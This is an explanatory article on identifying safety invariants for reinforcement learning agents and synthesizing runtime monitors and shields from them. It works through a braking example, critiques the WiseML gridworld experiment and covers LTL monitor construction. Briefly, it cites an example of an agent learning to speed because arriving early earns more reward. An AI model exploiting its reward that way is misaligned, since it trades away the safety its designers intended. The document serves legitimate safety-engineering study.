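# Finding safety invariants for reinforcement learning agents and building monitors from them

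## Invariants, monitors and reinforcement learning

A safety invariant is a condition that an agent must keep true at every step, such as a drone staying clear of buildings or a car staying short of a wall. A runtime monitor is a program that checks or enforces such a condition while the agent acts. Both ideas come from the verification of software and control systems, and researchers now apply them to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error. Building a working monitor requires identifying the right condition and writing the program that keeps it true. In 2019, Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues did both by hand in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They left identifying invariants systematically and synthesizing monitors automatically to later work.

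### The agent and its reward

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A state describes the situation at one moment. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent chooses actions by a rule called a policy, which today is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write this return as E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], where R(s_t, a_t) is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The recorded sequence of states and actions from a run is called a trace.

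This objective includes safety only if the designer adds it. *SMARLA* (2023), a paper on monitoring such agents, gives the example of a self-driving agent that learns to speed because arriving early earns more reward. The obvious remedy is to penalize each safety violation with a negative reward.

During training, the agent has to incur a penalty to learn from it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that even after exploration ends and the agent takes the best action it has found, nothing guarantees that the action is safe. Pranger and Könighofer tested penalties on a small grid with slippery tiles next to lava, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava. Over five runs, the unprotected agent settled on a reasonable average reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. On a second grid,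 with an opponent to avoid and the same penalty of −1, it never learned to stay away effectively. In a demonstration with two drones, however, Könighofer and colleagues report that the unprotected agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, after many of them. These examples show that penalties can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often, because they are toy worlds built by people who work on an alternative to penalties.

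Suppose that a safe route to the goal takes 20 steps, while a short route takes 10 but ends in lava with probability q. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into the lava gives −P. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the safe route has a return of 0.99^20, or about 0.818. The short route has an expected return of 0.99^10 × (1 − q − Pq), if any fall comes at the tenth step. With P = 1, the short route has the higher expected return whenever q is below about 4.8%, so an agent that accepts the risk is optimal under its reward. Raising P helps, but the amount needed depends on q, which the designer seldom knows beforehand. P must exceed about 8.6 to deter a 1% risk and about 95 to deter a 0.1% risk.

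For some requirements, no fixed penalty weight gives the correct solution. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties in deep learning, gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε for some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, where sin x equals ε. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x, whose minimum is always at an end of the interval. For c below 1 it is at π/2, which breaks the constraint, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple reinforcement learning problem in which no linear combination of rewards can induce the desired policy.

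Both results concern requirements with a budget, which allow a quantity to rise to a stated limit. A safety invariant has no budget, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties that apply only to violations. Theory favours penalties more here. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in a system without randomness, every penalty on failure above some finite size makes the optimal controllers safe wherever safety is still possible. The paper also cites a benchmark on which penalty methods outperformed an algorithm designed for constraints. But the theorem is about exact optima, which a neural network only approximates, and it does not cover the learning phase. The smallest sufficient penalty is also often impossible to compute, and a very large one can hamper exploration. A penalty is therefore a sensible training signal, but a condition that must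 hold from the first step of training needs some mechanism outside the reward.

### Three meanings of "invariant"

People use "invariant" to mean a condition they require, one that happens to hold in the runs they have seen, or one they can prove.

A required condition is a rule set by a person, such as "the car must not pass the 10 m mark". The current agent may well break it. In verification, such a rule is a safety property, which has the form "something bad never happens". Könighofer and colleagues note that any violation of a safety property can be seen in a finite part of a run. No finite part of a run can show that a liveness property, which has the form "something good eventually happens", has been violated.

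An observed regularity is a condition that held in every recorded trace. For example, a car might never have exceeded 4 m/s in ten thousand logged runs. This could be because the policy cannot produce a higher speed, or because no run started on a slope. The log is not enough to tell which, and the next round of training may break the regularity without anyone noticing. The regularity is still a useful candidate for proof.

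An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state, no unsafe state, and every successor of its own members under a given controller. Every run starts inside the set and each step stays inside it, so by induction no run of any length reaches an unsafe state. This proves safety without enumerating the runs. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) uses the same three conditions to verify a controller that stops a car for obstacles.

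A required condition can hold in every state that the system reaches and still fail the successor test. The test fails if any state, even one the system never reaches, satisfies the condition but has a successor that breaks it. *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, uses the standard name for such a state, a "counterexample to induction". The usual remedy is to add further conditions until they and the original are inductive together. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), which deals with proofs about hardware designs, notes that complex properties are often not inductive and that an engineer can supply extra lemmas to complete the induction. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) points out that the added conditions need not be inductive individually, provided that all of them together with the safety property are.

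An inductive invariant is specific to one controller, but training a reinforcement learning agent changes its controller at every update. The agent therefore needs a set that does not depend on its current policy.

A controlled invariant set is a set of safe states in which, from every state, the agent has at least one action whose possible successor states all lie in the set. An agent that starts inside the set and always takes such an action never reaches an unsafe state, even if its policy is otherwise poor. A system can have many such sets. The largest contains every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Massiani and colleagues call this largest set the viability kernel, while Könighofer and colleagues, who treat the environment as an opponent in a game, call it the winning region.

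### A car and a wall

A car at position x drives at speed v towards a wall at x = 10 m. Its brakes decelerate it at b = 2 m/s². The required condition is x ≤ 10, so a car that comes to rest against the wall counts as safe.

When the car is at x = 8 m and moving at 3 m/s, the condition holds with 2 m to spare. But the car needs v²/(2b) = 9/4 = 2.25 m to stop, so even if it brakes at once, it hits the wall one second later at 1 m/s. A program that checks only the position detects no violation during that second. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) describes the same problem with two cars, where the follower keeps accelerating for too long and, by the time it brakes, no choice within its physical limits can prevent the crash. A state closer to the wall gives a counterexample to induction. At 9.9 m and 1.2 m/s the condition still holds, but after a tenth of a second of full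 braking the car is at 10.01 m.

The stronger condition adds the stopping distance to the position:

x + v²/(2b) ≤ 10

The left side is the position where the car would stop if it started braking now. In the state above it equals 10.25, so the condition fails there. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, the stronger condition implies x ≤ 10. Braking also preserves the stronger condition. The position changes at rate v and the speed at rate −b, so the left side changes at rate v + v·(−b)/b = 0 until the car stops. Under acceleration A, the left side grows at rate v(1 + A/b).

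A car that starts at rest at 0 m also satisfies the condition, so the states that satisfy it form an inductive invariant for a controller that always brakes. If an agent chooses the actions instead, these states form a controlled invariant set, because the agent can brake in every one of them. This is the largest such set, since from any state outside it the car passes 10 m even under full braking. The function x + v²/(2b) − 10 is also a simple barrier certificate. It is positive on unsafe states, non-positive at the start, and cannot rise above zero while the car brakes.

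The size of a controlled invariant set matters because small ones are easy to find but often useless. For example, the states with x ≤ 10 and v = 0 form a controlled invariant set, but an agent confined to them can never move. Platzer similarly observes that if the safety property is that a car must not pass a stoplight, a controller that never moves the car satisfies it.

### From the condition to a program

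Identification is the task of finding the condition, here x + v²/(2b) ≤ 10, which we derived from the position of the wall, the strength of the brakes and some mechanics. Synthesis is the task of building a program that keeps the condition true. It requires additional facts because a computer selects actions only at intervals.

Suppose that the car can accelerate at A = 2 m/s² and that the agent decides every T = 0.5 s. When the car is at 6 m and moving at 3 m/s, its resting point is 8.25 m, so the stronger condition holds. If the agent then accelerates for one cycle, the car reaches 7.75 m at 4 m/s, and its resting point moves to 11.75 m. A program that checks the condition at each cycle and brakes when it finds the condition broken brakes too late.

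The check has to concern the end of the coming cycle. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, work through this problem for a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. With the wall in place of the end of the track, their test allows acceleration only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ 10

The first three terms give the position after one cycle of acceleration, and the last gives the stopping distance from the speed reached by then. With the numbers above, an agent moving at 3 m/s may accelerate if x is at most 4.25 m. A controller that may always brake, but accelerates only when this test succeeds, provably never passes the limit. The program then uses the test to check the learned policy, and overrides the agent if it chooses to accelerate when the test fails. The cycle time T is essential because, as Platzer remarks, systems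 are rarely safe without a bound on the controller's reaction time.

Finding the invariant and building the monitor can fail independently. A monitor that reacts instantly but checks only x ≤ 10 lets the car crash because that condition is too weak. The car can also crash with the stronger condition if the monitor is badly built and checks only the current state, without looking ahead.

A monitor, in the narrow sense, observes a run and reports whether an invariant holds. An enforcer is a monitor that can also block or replace an action. A shield is an enforcer computed from an invariant and an environment model, which describes the states that can follow each state and action. It ensures that a safe action always remains, a guarantee that many existing enforcers lack. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) observes that enforcers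 for systems without AI typically step in only once the trace would start to violate the specification. For a learning agent this may be too late, as it is for the car at 9.9 m.

According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield depends only on observed behaviour, an abstraction of the environment and the specification, so it needs no access to the inside of the neural network. The same shield can therefore guard a policy before, during and after training. However, its guarantee is only as reliable as its model of the environment. If rain reduces the braking to 1.5 m/s², a car at 7.75 m and 3 m/s still satisfies the condition calculated for a dry road, but it needs 3 m to stop and has only 2.25 m.

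Some modelling errors are less simple than wrong numbers. Selvaraj and colleagues describe two that let a faulty controller pass a formally correct safety proof. In one, the modelled obstacles adapt to the car, so a controller that never brakes can be proved safe because the obstacles always move out of its way. In the other, the assumptions are so restrictive that the car can only brake, so the proof establishes nothing about the controller. They derive conditions linking the assumptions to the invariant, under which a model with either error cannot be proved safe.

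## WiseML: invariants written by hand for a gridworld agent

In 2019, Mallozzi and colleagues used the WiseML framework to test five invariants they had written by hand. WiseML wraps a reinforcement learning agent in a "safety envelope" that checks each action before it reaches the environment. In the tests, the agent had to cross small grids containing water, a closed door and a light switch.

### From proposal to system

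The idea began in a four-page workshop paper. *Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018) proposed separating an agent's goals, which it learns from rewards, from its invariants, which a monitor protects. For a self-driving car, the goals might include staying in the middle of the lane and driving at the desired speed, and the invariants might include keeping a certain distance from other vehicles and not leaving the road. The paper suggested using functional safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for electronics in road vehicles, as a guide to which properties to monitor.

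The proposed monitor was predictive, so it would detect a violation before it happened. It would keep a simplified model of the system, update the model from sensor readings, and test each action on the model before allowing it. Without a model of the environment, it could predict violations only from the form of the invariant and the number of actions separating the agent from a violation. Prediction also takes time. While a monitor computes whether a car can cross an intersection within two seconds, the traffic light may turn red and make the answer useless.

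In 2018 Mallozzi and colleagues planned to generate these monitors from the invariants rather than write them by hand, using a method such as PREDIMO. PREDIMO takes properties specified as scenarios, along with partial knowledge of how the environment behaves, and produces a monitor that estimates how close a failure is and to what extent the system can still prevent it. They also planned to look at monitors based on game theory.

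The 2019 system is simpler. Its monitors check the current state and the proposed action but do not look further ahead. The designer specifies every monitor. Generating them automatically had been part of the plan for WiseML but was left for future work.

### The envelope

At each step, a perception component turns raw observations into facts such as "there is water ahead" or "the door is closed". Each invariant has its own monitor and its own context, the situation in which the invariant applies. A program called the meta-monitor switches on the monitors whose contexts match the current facts and switches off the rest. The active monitors then check the agent's proposed action.

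A monitor can run in enforcing mode or shaping mode. In enforcing mode, it blocks an action that would violate its invariant. The envelope then executes a replacement specified by the designer or, if there is none, has the agent choose another action. In shaping mode, the monitor allows the action and only changes the reward. A monitor in enforcing mode also changes the reward, so the agent can learn from violations that the monitor prevented. Using extra rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping.

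The envelope acts only on the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The designer describes each monitor in a configuration file that gives its name, pattern, context, invariant, mode and rewards. These monitors are enforcers but not shields, because their construction does not guarantee that a safe action always remains. The paper also gives no general rule for what happens when two monitors require different actions.

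Designers write the invariants using four patterns, which spare them from composing formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of states. The patterns come from a catalogue that Dwyer and colleagues compiled in the late 1990s from 555 specifications. In the formulas below, C is the context, A and B are conditions, □ means "always" and ♦ means "eventually":

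- **Absence**, C ⇒ □(¬A): A is never true.
- **Universality**, C ⇒ □(A): A is always true.
- **Precedence**, C ⇒ □(¬B W A): B does not happen before A. The operator W, "weak until", also allows A never to happen, as long as B never happens either.
- **Response**, C ⇒ □(A → ♦B): whenever A happens, B eventually follows.

Each monitor is a small state machine. It stays idle until its context holds, then becomes active, reaches a verdict of "respected" or "violated", and resets. It can therefore activate several times in a run, whereas the formulas, read literally, test the context only at the start. Precedence and response monitors have one more state because they track two events. A precedence monitor reacts to B and checks that A came earlier, while a response monitor reacts to A and then checks for B.

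### Water, light and a door

The agent occupies one cell of the grid and faces one of the four neighbouring cells. It can move forward, turn left, turn right, wait, or "toggle", which opens or closes a door and turns a light on or off at its switch. A wall with a door divides the grid into rooms, and the switch is next to the door. The goal is in the corner opposite the start. If the agent steps into water, it dies and restarts from its initial position. With the light off, the agent cannot see hazards in the next room.

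Mallozzi and colleagues wrote five invariants for this world:

| Pattern | Context | Invariant | Specified replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | The agent is near water | It never moves forward into water | None |
| Universality | The agent detects a light switch | The light is always on | None |
| Precedence | The agent detects a door | It does not enter the room before the light has been turned on | None |
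| Response | The agent detects a light switch | If the light is off, the agent toggles the switch | Toggle |
| Response | The agent detects a door | If the door is closed, the agent toggles the door | Toggle |

"Eventually" sets no deadline, so the two response invariants as written are liveness properties, and a monitor would never have reason to intervene. The researchers therefore made the monitors require the toggle at the very next step, which turns each invariant into a safety property. They justify this by their knowledge that an agent in this grid can always toggle immediately once it meets the condition. If a door could jam, the same monitor might require something impossible.

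The water invariant is easy to enforce for a similar reason. Unlike the car approaching the wall, the agent has no momentum, so it can safely turn or wait in any dry cell. The dry cells therefore form a controlled invariant set, and a monitor only has to check one cell ahead. The obvious rule of never stepping into water is already correct, so WiseML's grids test whether monitors can enforce a known invariant but barely test whether a designer can find one. On the slippery grid that Pranger and Könighofer used to test penalties, an agent can slide into lava that it did not try to enter, and a check for deliberate steps into the hazard would miss this.

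### The experiment

The researchers generated 30 random grids in each of five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. Water covered 25% of the free cells, and the generator checked that a path to the goal existed. On each of the 150 grids, they trained an agent ten times with WiseML and ten times without it, 3,000 runs in all. Both agents used A2C, a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good each state is. The agents could see only part of the larger grids at once, so they used a recurrent network as memory.

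The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 10 for dying, and a penalty of 0.005 for each step. The agent with WiseML also received a penalty of 0.1 for each violation. A run counted as converged if, for several consecutive episodes, the agent reached the goal in a stable number of steps, had a positive average reward, and predicted the value of its states with a loss below 0.01. Runs that did not converge stopped at a fixed limit, which ranged from 490,000 steps for the smallest grid to 2.25 million for the largest.

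The following results are for all five sizes. The last two columns cover only runs that converged.

| Grid | Converged with WiseML | Converged without | How much faster with WiseML | Average deaths per run without WiseML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96.33% | 78.00% | 45.96% | 4,483.83 |
| 9 × 9 | 91.33% | 47.67% | 38.77% | 8,301.93 |
| 11 × 11 | 80.67% | 33.00% | 41.64% | 5,970.11 |
| 13 × 13 | 55.33% | 9.00% | 41.07% | 2,663.88 |
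| 15 × 15 | 66.00% | 2.00% | 54.92% | 3,053.00 |

The agent with WiseML did not die in any run. This result mainly checks the implementation, because water is the only lethal hazard the paper describes and the monitor blocks every step into water that it perceives. If the perception and the code are correct, the agent cannot die.

Without WiseML, the converged runs on the 9 × 9 grids averaged about 8,302 deaths within a limit of 810,000 steps, or at least one death every 98 steps. In one example run, the unprotected agent kept dying long after it had converged, so convergence did not make its policy safe. Average death counts were lower on the two largest grid sizes, but those averages cover few runs. Of the 300 unprotected runs at each size, 9% (27 runs) converged on the 13 × 13 grids and 2% (six runs) on the 15 × 15 grids. These were probably among the easier cases, so the lower counts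 do not mean that large grids are safer.

The paper's headline claim that WiseML helps the agent converge "up to 55% faster" is based on the same six runs. These come from at most six of the 30 grids of that size, and the researchers couldn't compare convergence speeds on grids where the unprotected agent never converged. This exclusion may well understate WiseML's benefit, since it removes the runs in which the unprotected agent did worst. But an average from so few runs is too uncertain to support a precise figure. The gains of 39% to 46% on the other sizes are based on more data.

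The convergence rates are better evidence because they include every run. WiseML had the higher rate at all five grid sizes. On the 11 × 11 grids, 242 runs converged with WiseML, against 99 in the comparison, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The rates still depend somewhat on the step limit and on which grids the generator produced. For example, more WiseML runs converged on the 15 × 15 grids than on the 13 × 13 grids, although the larger grids should be harder.

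### Why the agent learned faster

Mallozzi and colleagues attribute the faster learning to runtime monitoring combined with reward shaping, but their envelope also did part of the task. The agent must open the door to reach the goal, and if it enters the next room with the light off, it cannot see the water there. The two response monitors handle the door and the light. As soon as the agent meets a monitor's condition, the envelope toggles the door or the light switch, whatever action the agent proposed.

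The unprotected agent has to discover these actions by trial and error. An agent that picks among the five actions at random toggles only one time in five, and a second toggle closes the door or turns the light off again. The paper describes its invariants as simple requirements unrelated to the agent's task, but it also calls turning on the light an implicit sub-goal. An invariant that requires the agent to open a door encodes knowledge about how to reach the goal rather than a safety requirement in any ordinary sense.

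Some of the gain probably does come from safety monitoring. When an unprotected agent steps into water, the episode ends and it returns to the start, so this may happen many times before it reaches the far side of the grid. When the monitor blocks the step, the agent continues from where it is and can explore further in the same episode. The penalty of 0.1 also gives it immediate feedback about the mistake.

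The convergence test may also favour WiseML. If an agent sometimes drowns and sometimes reaches the goal from the same cell, its returns differ by about 20, so the value of that cell is hard to predict. The value loss may therefore stay above the limit of 0.01 even after the agent has found a good route. An agent that cannot die does not have this source of error. The lower convergence rates without WiseML could partly reflect the deaths themselves rather than slower discovery of the route.

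The experiment cannot separate these effects because it compares only the complete envelope with no envelope. Testing the water monitor alone would have shown how much blocking contributes, and testing an unprotected agent whose door and light worked automatically would have shown the value of the two toggles. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper makes: an agent learns this task more reliably when a program blocks its fatal moves, penalises its violations and performs two useful actions for it.

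### Perfect perception

The record of no deaths also depends on a perfect perception layer and correctly modelled requirements, as Mallozzi and colleagues state. The first assumption is easy to meet in a gridworld, because software can read the contents of a cell exactly. A robot would have to recognise water from camera images or other sensor data, probably with a learned model that sometimes fails.

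Even rare perception failures would break the safety guarantee, and they could cause many deaths because the monitor has to intervene so often. If an agent with WiseML tried to enter water as often as the unprotected agent died on the 9 × 9 grids, and perception missed the water in 1% of those attempts, the agent would die about 83 times per run. The real number of attempts could be lower, because the agent learns from the penalties, or higher, because a blocked attempt no longer ends the episode.

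This also limits an advantage the researchers claim over a blocker that others had trained on human decisions. They accept that their hand-written monitors recognise fewer kinds of violation, but say the monitors always block the violations they specify. That guarantee holds only if the perception layer supplies the right facts. If a robot's perception relies on machine learning, perception errors enter the system before the monitor can check anything.

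The water monitor detects water from the agent's observations, which are unreliable in the dark. The rule that the light must be on before the agent enters a room therefore protects the information the monitor needs. If a designer wrote only the water rule, the invariant would be correct, but the monitor could still fail in an unlit room. The researchers avoided this because they knew how the agent's vision worked. A systematic method for finding invariants would have to supply that kind of knowledge.

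### Training and deployment

WiseML's design keeps the envelope active after training, but the researchers used it only during learning and left execution-time tests for future work. If the envelope stays on, the water monitor should work as before, since it does not depend on the agent's policy. It is not known how the trained agent would behave without the envelope.

Removing the envelope after training could expose weaknesses that do not appear in any of the 3,000 runs. An agent that always trained inside the envelope has never lost 10 for drowning, which equals the penalty for 2,000 steps. It has lost only 0.1 for each attempt to enter the water, which equals the penalty for 20 steps. This is enough to discourage attempts, because a blocked step gains nothing, but it does not teach the agent how dangerous water is. The agent may also have relied on the envelope to open doors.

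### The two tasks after 2019

Mallozzi and colleagues left larger experiments, with other algorithms and more complex environments, for future work. They also left the systematic identification of invariants and the automatic synthesis of monitors, and their experiment shows why these two tasks matter. A person had to know that water kills, that darkness hides it and that toggling is always possible, and then choose a pattern, a context, a mode and rewards for each monitor. Doing this by hand is feasible for five rules in a world that the same people designed.

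Mallozzi's Swedish licentiate thesis, *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2018), lists two related papers in preparation with some of the same co-authors, one on safety monitors that adapt themselves and the other on combining controller synthesis with reinforcement learning. Neither title appears among the publications in Mallozzi's doctoral thesis, *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2021).

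The later chapters of the doctoral thesis that reprints the WiseML paper describe CROME, a tool for specifying robot missions. The designer writes each goal with a pattern and a context, much as in WiseML. CROME turns the goals into contracts, which state what a component assumes about its environment and what it guarantees, and checks them for conflicts. If a controller can satisfy a goal in a given model of the environment, CROME generates one as a state machine. This automates the step from a written requirement to a program, though a person still has to supply the requirements. The resulting program controls the robot, whereas a monitor would check the decisions of a learned policy.

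For future work, Mallozzi proposes to bring learning back by synthesizing a correct policy and then using reinforcement learning to assess how close it is to optimal. The plans do not include finding invariants systematically or synthesizing WiseML's monitors.

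## Turning a written invariant into a monitor

Mallozzi and colleagues built WiseML's monitors by hand, although they note in their background section that programs could already generate monitors from formulas and that existing mappings translate their four patterns into LTL automatically. Translation does not establish whether a formula means what its author intended, or whether any program can keep it true.

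### Generating the checking program

In 2002, Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, gave an algorithm that reads a formula and writes the program that checks it. They developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center for testing software. Their formulas describe the past, with operators such as "once", which is true if its condition holds now or held at any earlier step. WiseML's rule that the light should have been turned on before the agent enters a room becomes:

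enter → once(light)

The algorithm lists the formula and all its parts, four in this case, and generates code that evaluates the smallest parts first. Most parts depend only on the current step. The exception is once(light), which is true now if the light is on now or if once(light) was true one step ago. The generated program therefore stores two bits for each part, one for the current step and one for the previous step. The door rule needs 8 bits, however long the run. The running time is proportional to the length of the run multiplied by the size of the formula.

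A formula about the past is either true or false at each step. But LTL formulas usually describe the future, and a monitor sees only the beginning of a run that might continue forever. So Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), which they first defined in *Monitoring of real-time properties* (2006). After a finite run, the verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if no continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With only two verdicts, a monitor could not distinguish a rule that has not been broken yet from one that can no longer be broken.

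### An automaton for the door rule

Let A mean "the light is on" and B mean "the agent enters the room". As a formula about the future, the door rule is ¬B W A, so B does not happen before A. Bauer and colleagues' construction turns it into a monitor in six steps:

1. Write down the formula and its negation. The negation is ¬A U (B ∧ ¬A), where U, "until", requires its second condition to come true eventually. It describes a run in which the agent enters while the light is off and has never been on.
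2. Translate both into Büchi automata, which are state machines that read infinite sequences. The machine for the rule waits in state a₀ while the light is off and the agent stays out. It moves to a₁ when the light comes on and stays there. The machine for the negation waits in b₀ under the same conditions, then moves to b₁ if the agent enters in the dark and stays there. A machine that has no move for the current step gets stuck.
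3. For each state, check whether the machine could still accept some infinite sequence from there. All four states pass.
4. Treat the states that passed as accepting states for finite sequences. The first machine now accepts a finite run exactly when some continuation obeys the rule, and the other accepts it exactly when some continuation breaks the rule.
5. Make both machines deterministic, so that each has exactly one move at every step. Here this only requires a "dead" state for a machine that is stuck.
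6. Run the two machines side by side and merge any states that behave identically. If both machines are alive, the verdict is inconclusive. If only the machine for the rule is alive, the verdict is true, and if only the machine for the negation is alive, it is false.

The result has three states:

| State | Light off, agent stays out | Light on | Agent enters with the light off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
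| Waiting (a₀, b₀) | Waiting | Satisfied | Violated | Inconclusive |
| Satisfied (a₁, dead) | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | True |
| Violated (dead, b₁) | Violated | Violated | Violated | False |

Bauer and colleagues work through a similar rule, that a C++ program should not start a thread before initialization has finished. They write it with U, which also requires initialization to finish eventually. The monitor has the same three states, because no finite run can show that initialization will never finish.

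In the worst case, the monitor can have on the order of 2^(2^n) states, where n is the length of the formula. Step 2 can produce a number of states exponential in n, and step 5 can produce a number exponential in that. For n = 5, the bound is already about 4.3 billion. Some formulas need deterministic monitors of doubly exponential size. A program can avoid the second exponential increase by skipping step 5 and tracking all the states that each machine might be in, but each update then takes more work.

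The worst case seems to be rare in practice. Bauer and colleagues tested their generator, the publicly available LTL3 Tools, on the specifications behind Dwyer's catalogue, from which WiseML takes its patterns. Of the 97 usable LTL formulas, 54 produced monitors with about as many states as the formula had symbols. The other 43 each produced a single-state monitor whose verdict is always "inconclusive". Monitor size is therefore not much of an obstacle for rules like WiseML's, but a large share of the formulas that engineers write have no useful monitor.

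### What the formulas literally require

Mallozzi and colleagues note that checking a formula's syntax is easy, but guaranteeing that it matches an engineer's intuition is much harder. Patterns are supposed to help, but several of WiseML's published formulas still differ from the accompanying prose.

Read literally, WiseML's formulas test the context C only at the first step of a run, because no temporal operator surrounds it. In the absence pattern, C ⇒ □(¬A), if the agent starts with no water nearby, C is false and the implication is true whatever happens later. A monitor generated from this formula would report "true" at the first step and would still report "true" if the agent walked into water at step 40.

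If C is true at the first step, the formula forbids A for the rest of the run. This is harmless for water, but the universality pattern has the same form, and WiseML uses that pattern to require that the light is on when the agent detects a switch. Read literally, that formula requires an agent that starts near a switch to keep the light on for the rest of the run, even after it moves away from the switch.

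Specification Patterns, the website of Dwyer's catalogue, gives a different formula for a ban that starts with an event. On its page *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, "P is false after Q" is □(Q → □(¬P)), which tests Q at every step. The catalogue also covers "after Q until R", where the ban lifts once R occurs. If Q is the context C and R is the absence of C, this reduces to □(C → ¬A). WiseML's state machines, which reset and can activate again, behave much more like this last formula than like the published formula.

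| Formula | When it tests C | How long it forbids A if C holds |
|---|---|---|
| C ⇒ □(¬A) | At the first step | For the rest of the run |
| □(C → □(¬A)) | At every step | For the rest of the run |
| □(C → ¬A) | At every step | For that step |

The precedence pattern has a less visible problem. Within its context, WiseML's formula is □(¬B W A), which puts an "always" in front of the door rule. Mallozzi and colleagues explain that when B becomes true, the monitor checks that A "has become true in the past". But □(¬B W A) is equivalent to □(B → A), which does not mention the past. The proof takes two lines:

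- If □(¬B W A) holds, then ¬B W A holds at every step, which requires A or ¬B at that same step. This is B → A.
- If B → A holds at every step, then B never occurs without A. Starting from any step, B therefore cannot occur before the next A, so ¬B W A holds there.

Suppose an agent turns the light on at step 3 and off at step 5, then enters the room at step 7. This satisfies the prose, because the light was on earlier, but violates the formula, because the light is off at step 7. The formula is the better safety rule in WiseML's grids, because the agent cannot see water in a dark room. A monitor built from the prose would check whether the light had ever been on, so it would let the agent enter the dark room.

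The door's response formula contains a simpler mistake. It requires the agent to respond to a closed door with an action that the paper defines as toggling a light switch. The authors evidently meant the general "toggle" action, which also opens doors, and their implementation uses it. A program that generated the monitor from the published definitions could not detect this mistake.

Automatic tools can introduce such errors too. *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns* (2019), a bug report from the German research institute fortiss, describes errors in software that generates formulas from the same catalogue. For "P is absent before R", the correct formula is ♦R → (¬P U R), but the software produced ♦P → (¬P U R). The wrong formula raises a false alarm in any run where P happens and R never does. For "P holds until R", the software produced ♦P → (P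 U R) instead of ♦R → (P U R). This error is more dangerous because it hides violations. If P never holds and R happens at step 5, the run breaks the rule but satisfies the generated formula.

### Rules with no deadline

A response rule, □(A → ♦B), is a liveness property, so no finite run can refute it. If A has happened and B has not, B might still happen later. No finite run can establish the rule either, because A might happen again without any B after it. The verdict is therefore inconclusive after every finite run, and the monitor has only one state.

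Bauer and colleagues call a finite run "ugly" if no finite continuation can produce a verdict of true or false. They call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly runs. Every safety property is monitorable, and so is every property that a finite run can establish, such as ♦B. Some monitorable formulas, such as ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ □p, belong to neither group. While the verdict on this formula is open, a step with r makes it true and a step with none of p, q and r makes it false, so a verdict is always possible. But if every step of an infinite run satisfies only q, the run violates the formula without ever producing a verdict.

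WiseML's monitors require an immediate response, written in LTL as □(A → X B), which means that whenever A holds, B must hold at the next step. A step with A followed by a step without B violates this property. An enforcer can prevent the violation by replacing whatever the agent proposes after A with B.

A rule with a longer deadline is also a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a signal that must rise within five steps of another. A monitor for this rule only has to count steps. An enforcer could wait until the fifth step to intervene, which would interfere less with learning, but by then the agent may be three cells away from the light switch, and no single action could meet the deadline. The enforcer would therefore have to know how far the agent can move away and still get back in time.

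### What an enforcer can keep true

A monitor that can report a violation may not be able to prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterizes the policies that one program can enforce by observing another and stopping it before it breaks a rule. Later authors often call this mechanism a truncation automaton because it cuts the run short. According to Basin and colleagues' (2012) summary of Schneider's result, the mechanism can enforce only safety properties.

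The restriction exists because the mechanism must accept or reject each action based only on the current run so far. The slide deck *Science of Security Historical Perspective* lists "don't send a message after reading file F" among the enforceable policies. "Every request is serviced" is not enforceable because it sets no deadline for the response. A rule that the value of x must not be correlated with the value of y is also unenforceable, because correlation is a property of many runs together and no single run can violate it.

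Stopping is a reasonable response for a program that reads files, since a stopped program does nothing further. It may be the wrong response for a physical agent, since a car moving at 3 m/s keeps rolling after its control program halts.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker extended Schneider's theory with edit automata, which can also suppress an action or insert one without ending the run. *More Enforceable Security Policies* shows that automata with these powers enforce a larger class of policies. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". An edit automaton can hold back each payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. If no confirmation comes, the payment never takes place, so the rule still holds.

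This only works if an action has the same effect later as it would have had now. A delayed payment usually has the same effect, but a delayed steering movement does not, because the car will be somewhere else. WiseML's enforcers can replace an action, but they must choose the replacement immediately. Edit automata therefore add less for agents in a changing physical world than the theory might suggest.

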